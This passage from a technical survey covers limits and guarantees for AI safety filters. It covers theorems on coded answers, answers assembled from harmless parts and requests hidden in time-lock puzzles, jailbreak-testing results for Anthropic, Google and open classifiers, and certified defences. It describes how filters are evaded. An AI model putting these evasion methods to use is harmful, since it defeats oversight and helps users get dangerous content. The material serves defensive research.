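These theorems concern the worst case, with no limit on length. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many harmful texts, and a filter that contains the full list makes no mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems. Amer and colleagues add that no general method produces the right filter for every length limit, but this doesn't mean that the filter for a particular limit is unavailable or needs a lot of computation. The theorems also put no lower bound on the average error, since a filter's infinitely many mistakes may all concern texts that nobody ever receives.

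Some questions about programs are also easier to answer. If every program is guaranteed to finish within a known number of steps, the filter can run each one in isolation and see what it does. Software that monitors a program as it runs can stop it just before it deletes a file, without having predicted the deletion.

### Coded answers and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues prove another impossibility theorem, which does cover answers of limited length. They assume that the user may have a private code, that the model can answer in any code the user describes, and that a coded version of a harmful text is also harmful if the reader can decode it. Any harmless-looking text can stand for a harmful one under some code. A filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the code must therefore block everything or nothing.

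This standard is so strict that it forbids "good morning", because some code turns that phrase into a stranger's address. But a user who wrote that code would already have the address. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually doesn't know the answer in advance and needs a code that works on any text. The theorem is therefore about the worst case. They note that it doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, where the user has to describe the code.

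Anthropic's earlier filter judged answers on their own, and Cunningham and colleagues found that it missed some whose meaning was clear only from the prompt. Anthropic replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the conversation, and testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

A user can also assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Suppose one conversation reveals the street where a stranger lives and another reveals the house number. Neither answer is an address, so a filter that judges each answer separately passes both. Even a system that can give only two answers can reveal anything one bit at a time, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no questions about a door code. The harm probability h(x) can be zero for every prompt in such a series, because no single answer is harmful.

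This limit applies to both exact rules and learned filters. It matters more for determined users than for ordinary use, because someone has to choose the parts and combine them. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this can take knowledge the user lacks. For example, a model that can write every letter of the alphabet gives out all the parts of every written secret, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't know their order.

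### Cryptographic barriers

Even if an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove limits on fast filters in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the solution as 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits and a huge number of squarings. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the factors can finish much faster than by doing the squarings one after another.

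The theorem on input filters starts with any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. It shows that there is a model, and a second source of prompts, such that

- prompts from the second source make the model give harmful answers;
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof relies on the random numbers a program uses when it writes prompts by sampling. The second source replaces these numbers with a harmful request locked inside a puzzle. The puzzle looks random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve it, so the prompt looks ordinary. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The theorem applies only to filters that accept harmless prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that refuses everything.

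Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They assume that recognising the harm can take far more computation than the filter has. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They agree that an output filter is easy to build if the harm is easy to recognise, as with an address in plain text.

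Both theorems are worst-case results, showing that for every fast filter there is a model that defeats it using a special mode built for that purpose. Ball and colleagues argue that this is the right test for an outside auditor, who can't inspect the model and needs a filter that works on every model. But they also conclude that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, which doesn't follow for a model without such a mode. The theorems don't cover probes, which are filters that read the model's internal values. A probe can use what the model has already computed, including the solution to a puzzle, without repeating the work.

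Ball and colleagues also tested two small open filters on 1,097 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through and ShieldGemma 79%. With encoded prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding. The filters then checked the answers to the unencoded prompts that had got through. Llama Guard 2 passed 59% to 67% of these answers and ShieldGemma 83% to 90%. Some of the answers may have been harmless, so these last figures aren't miss rates.

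### Learning what is harmful from examples

The theorems so far take the definition of harm as given. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that must infer it from examples. An adversary picks a set K of wanted texts and a set H of harmful texts, which may overlap, from lists of candidate sets that the learner knows. It then reveals members of both sets in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. From some point on, the learner must always produce new texts that are in K but not in H. If there are only finitely many such texts, or none, it must eventually refuse every time. Refusing when there are infinitely many counts as failure.

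An example shows why this can be impossible. Let K be all the whole numbers. H contains all the even numbers and either the odd numbers up to some limit or every odd number. Whenever the learner offers an odd number that could still be safe, such as 7, the adversary raises the limit and reveals 7 as harmful. If this goes on forever, every number is harmful, and the learner should have refused. If the learner stops offering such numbers, the adversary stops raising the limit, and infinitely many odd numbers are safe.

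Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language from examples, which E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 is impossible in general. Without the safety condition, generation is always possible in this framework. Their proof of the comparison with Gold's problem has a gap, because it relies on the latest of infinitely many moments, which may not exist. But they also prove separately, with an argument much like the example above, that no learner succeeds with certain lists of candidates.

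This is again a worst-case result. The sets are infinite, the adversary chooses the order of the examples, and a learner fails even if it makes only one mistake in every billion texts. According to the paper, the learner can succeed if every candidate for K contains infinitely many texts outside every candidate for H, because it can then assume the smallest K and the largest H that fit the examples so far. The number example doesn't meet this condition because one candidate for H contains everything. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a very broad definition of harm can make the task impossible, while the task is achievable with narrow definitions.

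### Whether more filtering reaches a floor

Dutt and colleagues argue that support-preserving training leaves a "harm floor" that filters with limited resources can't get below. They tested filters that can query the model at most q times per prompt. The simplest samples q answers and returns the one with the lowest risk score. Some prompts were cybersecurity questions designed to draw out harmful answers, and others were requests from a public set of unsafe prompts. The table shows the share of returned answers that counted as harmful.

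| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Dutt and colleagues read these figures as levelling off above zero. That is a fair reading for the smaller model, but a steady decline fits the larger model's figures just as well. Sampling 16 times as many answers halved the larger model's harm rate. If every further 16-fold increase also halved it, the rate at q = 64 would be 0.085, close to the measured 0.09. The rate would eventually approach zero, but so slowly that reaching 0.01 would take about 330,000 answers per prompt.

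The measurements also depend on keywords, because the filter's risk score and the label that marks an answer as harmful both come from the words in the answer. The label is based on signs such as step-by-step instructions and terms for software exploits. An explanation of how to defend a system could contain both, and if every reasonable answer to a prompt uses such words, no amount of sampling would help. Dutt and colleagues say that their labels rely on simple rules rather than human judgement, and that the measured floors are not definitive lower bounds.

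They formally claim that for each q there is a positive number c_q such that every filter limited to q queries leaves a harm rate of at least c_q. This is false as stated. A filter that ignores the model and always returns the same refusal makes no queries, so it meets the definition, but its harm rate is zero.

The claim becomes true if the filter must return one of the q sampled answers. All q are harmful with probability h(x)^q, so the harm rate can't be zero. But this minimum can be extremely low, such as 10^-32 when h(x) is 1% and q is 16. A harm rate of 0.09 after 64 samples must therefore come mostly from prompts for which nearly every answer counted as harmful, or from a risk score that rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

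The paper's appendix also gives a lower bound proportional to d/m, where m is the number of queries and d measures how complex the harmful set is. This bound approaches zero as m grows, so it doesn't support a fixed floor either.

### Error rates of deployed classifiers

The filters that companies use perform much better than the small open ones. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

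Cunningham and colleagues compare four later versions, all designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited outside testers to find a single method for getting detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table, a "serious weakness" is a method that worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column gives the share of real queries that each system would refuse.

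| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newest system has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single case, which is weak evidence. If the system were as vulnerable as the oldest one in the table, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. It clearly uses less computation, at 3.5% of the oldest system's amount.

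The 0.050% comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025. It includes justified refusals, so the system would wrongly refuse at most 0.050% of queries. The figure of one in 198,000 isn't a miss rate, because most attempts probably never produced a harmful answer for the filter to miss, and a "serious weakness" is a method its finder can reuse, not a single answer.

The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers. When the probe was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got past it. Those attacks were not designed to defeat this probe, so an attacker who adapts to it may do better. With automated tools and considerable effort, expert testers outside the main programme found methods that worked against the two-stage system on every target question.

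In the newest system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Any harmful answers in the other 94.5% get through, however good the larger classifier is. The probe therefore needs a very low miss rate, but it can raise many false alarms because the larger classifier corrects most of them.

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms and misses separately on nine sets of prompts, because a probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. They also tried a two-stage filter, in which the probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini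 alone, although the uncertainty was large. But these methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the filter.

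## Guarantees that allow a small probability of harm

A system that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but nobody would use it. For a useful system, developers have to decide how small the probability of harm must be. If each use has a harm probability of at most p, N uses produce at most pN harmful answers on average, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is also at most pN. Both bounds come from adding up the probabilities, so they hold even if the uses aren't independent. A developer can choose a tolerable average number of harmful answers and divide it by N to get the largest acceptable p.

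### Two budgets

Suppose an assistant answers 2.6 billion messages a day. Its developer will tolerate 1,000 insulting answers a day, but for answers that help someone cause a catastrophe, the limit is an expected total of 0.001 over ten years.

| | Insult | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the period | 2.6 billion (a day) | 9.5 trillion (ten years) |
| Tolerated number | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Largest acceptable p | 4 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-16 |
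| Expected number if p is 10^-12 | 0.003 | 9.5 |

A probability of one in a trillion is far lower than the developer needs for insults, but for catastrophic answers it would allow nine or ten in a decade. Testing can't show that p is as low as 10^-16. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 3 × 10^16 harmless answers, or some 30,000 years of this traffic.

The relevant N may be much smaller than the total traffic. If only a million messages in ten years come from people who would act on a catastrophic answer, a p of 10^-9 is enough. But the bound then has to hold for the prompts those people choose.

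### "Almost surely safe" generation

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, propose a way to generate safe answers without retraining the model. They treat writing an answer as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice, a token, has a cost and leads to a new state. The state is the list of numbers inside the network after it has read the text so far, which is why they call it a process in latent space. A "task cost" is low for helpful answers, and a separate cost model assigns a "safety cost" to harmful text.

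One goal is to keep the total safety cost of every answer within a budget. A limit on the average cost is weaker. With a budget of 10, a system in which one answer in 100 has a cost of 500 and the rest have none meets the average limit, because its average is 5, even though that one answer has 50 times the budgeted cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses an average limit. Its method solves that problem when it ranks complete answers, but is only a heuristic for token-by-token decoding.

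To enforce the stricter limit, Ji and colleagues add a safety state to the process, a number that starts at the budget and falls as the answer incurs safety costs. If it reaches zero, a penalty n replaces the task cost. Their theorem covers the case where n is infinite. Any positive probability of an unsafe answer would then make the average cost infinite, so a solution with a finite average cost must give unsafe answers a probability of exactly zero. They also prove that an optimal rule based on the network's internal numbers is optimal for the text, among rules that depend on the text only through those numbers.

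This doesn't contradict the positive-probability argument, because the optimal rule chooses tokens to minimise the cost instead of sampling them from the softmax. A finite penalty can be enough. Suppose a refusal has a task cost of 5 and a harmful answer has a task cost of 1. With a penalty of 100 for harm, the refusal has the lower total cost, and an exact solution would choose it every time.

The paper explains "almost surely" as "with probability approaching one". The theorem proves the stronger claim that the term usually expresses, a probability of exactly one, but assumes that a solution with finite cost exists and that the software finds it. "Safe" means only that the cost model's total stays within the budget, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the cost model gives it a low cost.

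The practical version, InferenceGuard, solves the problem only approximately. It generates up to 512 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A small trained network, the critic, predicts whether an unfinished answer will stay within the budget. If no candidate looks safe, InferenceGuard tries again, but after the last try it continues with the candidates it has. The table gives results for Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which has.

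| Model and method | Within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500 with safety state | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, no search | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best of 200 with safety state | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

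These are large improvements, but 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. If Beaver's 100% covers all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.09% on the share of answers over budget for prompts of the same kind. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so the figures show how well the search meets the budget as scored by that model. Another method in the comparison chose tokens mainly by their safety cost and kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within budget, but its average reward fell to 0.01. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees hold for jailbreaks.

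### Domain certification

A different approach allows each unwanted text a small probability and bounds that probability for every possible prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) designs it for assistants with a narrow job, such as a health chatbot that should never help with tax fraud. The method, VALID, uses a large model L, which writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model G. The guide is trained only on text about the permitted subject and does not receive the user's prompt.

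VALID works as follows:

1. L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The software computes L(y | x) and G(y), the probabilities that the two models give to this text.
3. It returns y if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise it discards y and tries again. After T failures, it declines to answer.

The probability that the whole system M returns y then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the prompt:

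M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

If y fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it for that prompt. If y passes, L generates it with a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each try. There are at most T tries, so the system returns y with a probability of at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

Suppose an answer about tax fraud has 20 tokens, and the health guide gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024, or 2^-10. With k = 6 and T = 1, the bound is 2^120 × 2^-200 = 2^-80, or about 8 × 10^-25. A hostile prompt might make L give each token a probability of 1/2, but the answer would fail the test because its probability under L would be far higher than under the guide. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token health answer a probability of 1/8, the bound is 2^60, which places no restriction on that answer because a probability can't exceed 1.

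Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of good answers. In all three tests, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10^-10. For the medical system, they also chose k so that a single limit covered every off-topic text in the test set. They then measured how many questions the system still answered correctly on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark.

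| Limit on each off-topic text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| 10^-10 | 47.7% |

When the limit on the probability of any given off-topic text was set to 10^-5, the system rejected 15% of good answers. At ten requests a second, that limit still allows such a text to appear up to about nine times a day on average.

The paper suggests limiting the probability of each unwanted text to about 10^-9 for a developer who handles ten requests a second and can accept one bad answer a year. At about 320 million requests a year, any one of these texts would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But the limit applies to each text separately, so if 1,000 unwanted texts each have a probability of 10^-9, the system could produce about 300 of them a year.

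The number of possible wordings makes this gap much larger. In the tax fraud example, suppose each of the 20 tokens has eight suitable alternatives, and each resulting text has a probability of at most 2^-80. There are 2^60 such texts, so their total probability is at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. With 16 alternatives there are 2^80 texts, and the bounds add up to 1, so they no longer limit the total probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum for the whole forbidden set, so their certificates cover individual texts from a finite test set.

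A threshold that didn't grow with length would bound the probability of the whole set of harmful outputs. If the test were L(y | x) ≤ 2^k × G(y), the total probability of harm would be at most T × 2^k × g, where g is the chance that the guide produces something harmful. A tester could estimate g by sampling from the guide, without considering any prompts. But good answers would fail the test too. In the paper's illustration, L assigns each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide assigns it 0.05, so the ratio doubles with every token and reaches about a million after 20. To accept that answer, 2^k has to be at least a million, and g must then be below 10^-15 to give a bound of 10^-9.

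Another drawback is that the guide doesn't see the prompt. A tax guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where it is a good answer, or about showering, where it is a bad one. Emde and colleagues also say that a small guide may not distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. The method is therefore better suited to keeping a medical assistant from discussing tax fraud than to keeping it from giving dangerous medical advice.

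### How such a bound fits with the theorems on elicitation

Wolf and colleagues proved that, for a certain kind of mixture, a prompt can make any possible behaviour likely. Under VALID, a text can have a positive probability even though no prompt can make it likely. In the example, no prompt can raise the probability of that answer above 2^-80.

The two results conflict only if the bounds for all harmful texts add up to less than the total probability of harmful text that the theorem predicts. With 16 alternatives per token, the bounds allow that total to reach one, so a system could have a tiny certified probability for each harmful text and still give some harmful answer to most hostile prompts. Where the sum is small, as with eight alternatives, the system can't be a mixture of the kind the theorem requires. It would resemble Flat, the hypothetical assistant for which no wording of the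 prompt can raise the risk.

### Certified input defences

Other certificates cover all prompts close to a known one. Suppose a detector flags harmful requests, and the software hides each token of a request with 90% probability before the detector processes it. The detector flags a particular request 95% of the time under this random hiding. If a hostile user replaces five of its tokens, the software hides all five with a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%, and the detector then receives the same input as before the change. The replacement can therefore lower the detection rate by at most 41 percentage points, to 54%. The system can detect the altered request reliably by repeating the random hiding many times and taking a majority vote.

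This technique is called randomised smoothing. Its probability is over the random changes that the defence makes. The guarantee holds for every set of five replacements, but not for a rewording that replaces 30 tokens. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) study changes that preserve meaning, such as synonyms. They group similar noisy versions of the text to discard those that distort it, and they report tighter bounds with less computation than earlier methods.

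SmoothLLM, which provided the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that the attack still works with a probability of at most ε after those changes. Suppose an attack depends on 20 characters, SmoothLLM changes each with a probability of 10%, and k is 2. Under the original assumption, the attack fails in each copy with a probability of at least 61%, and in most of 11 copies with a probability of at least 77%. Under the newer assumption, if ε is 10%, the 77% falls to 63%. Both figures depend on an assumption about the attack, and a hostile user can look for an attack that violates it.

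Certificates of this kind can need a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million noisy samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, taking about two weeks on eight high-end chips. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own. If their errors were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 was wrong. The paper makes no claim about all 50 together.

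### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a filter's threshold. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) summarises split conformal prediction, in which these examples are held out from training. Suppose a developer has 99 harmful answers, and the filter gives each a score. The developer sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores, and the filter blocks any answer that scores at least that high. A new harmful answer gets through only if it scores lower than all 99. If the new answer and the original 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of drawing them is equally likely, each has the same chance of scoring lowest. The filter therefore misses the new one with a probability of at most 1%.

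The argument requires no assumptions about how the filter works. The probability is taken over the random draw of both the 99 examples and the new answer. If a hostile user searches for a low-scoring answer, that answer is no longer exchangeable with the examples, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Guaranteeing a small miss rate also requires many examples, and a rate of one in a million would require 999,999 harmful answers.

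The 1% is an average over all kinds of harmful answer. If 5% of harmful answers are disguised, and the filter misses 20% of those but none of the others, it still misses only 1% overall. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual case is generally impossible with a finite sample, though newer methods can give guarantees for chosen topics or groups.

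*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this idea to agents' tool calls. Text from an untrusted web page may influence the body of an email but should never set its recipient. If recipients make up 1% of all arguments, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that every recipient is wrong. An overall limit would have to be 0.01% to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for recipients. The paper instead sets a separate threshold for each argument role that has enough examples, and pools the rarest roles. Its guarantee for each role requires exchangeability, or fresh calibration after conditions change.

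Conformal methods can also change what the model writes. The usual approach splits an answer into claims and deletes the doubtful ones, which can leave text that is hard to use. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead makes the model more likely to produce whole answers from a high-confidence region.

### PAC guarantees

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee combines a limit on the error rate with a confidence level. Clopper–Pearson bounds are a simple example. Nazeri and colleagues apply them to a single fixed prompt, so the probability is over the model's sampling and doesn't cover other prompts. With only 1,000 generated tokens per setting, the upper bounds in four of their experiments ranged from about 4% to 28%, even though direct sampling had found no harmful answers.

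*Lumos* (2025) covers many prompts by describing a random procedure that generates them. In its privacy test, the procedure includes each of several helper instructions with a fixed probability and puts them in random order. The test gives lower and upper bounds on the chance that the model doesn't reveal private information. Because this chance is an average over prompts, it can be high even if the model often reveals private information on a particular prompt. If there were 20 instructions and the procedure included each half the time, any given combination would appear about once in a million prompts.

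A developer who certifies several groups of cases needs more data for each group. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough, and divides the permitted chance of a false certificate equally among the groups. To show with 95% confidence that one group has an error rate of at most 1%, the developer needs 299 cases without an error. To show this for 20 groups with 95% confidence overall, the developer needs 597 cases without an error in each group. The cases must be new, because the developer may have chosen the groups and thresholds to suit the old ones.

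Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the judge instead of the model, and use the same labelled examples for training and certification. This is normally unsafe, because a flexible judge can memorise its training examples. Their solution is to adapt an existing judge with a change that takes very few bits to describe. There are at most 2^b changes of b bits, so if b is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample well by luck. In a simple version of the bound, with 95% confidence and n examples,

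true error ≤ error on the sample + √((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

BeaverTails, one of the paper's datasets, has about 300,000 entries. For a dataset of that size, an 80-bit change, as in one of the paper's examples, adds about one percentage point to the bound. A change of 800,000 bits, the low end for the standard method, adds 96 points, which makes the bound useless.

Lamb and colleagues used their compact changes to certify error rates of at most 17% to 23% on BeaverTails, depending on the judge. The added term is small, so most of this error is real disagreement with the labels. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the labelled sample, and the error rate is an average over prompts and answers from one fixed source. A change to the model, its system prompt, its decoding settings or its users' prompts requires a new certificate.

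A judge can have a low error rate and still miss harmful answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that passes everything is wrong only 0.01% of the time. To bound the harm that gets through, a developer has to separately certify the miss rate, which is the share of harmful answers the judge passes, using enough harmful examples.

The confidence level also matters when the allowed probability of harm is very small. A certificate with 95% confidence comes from a procedure that can fail one time in 20, which is a poor basis for keeping the chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000. A tester can reduce the chance of a false certificate from 5% to one in a million with less than five times as many harmless answers (about 14/p instead of 3/p), but the extra answers protect only against an unlucky sample.
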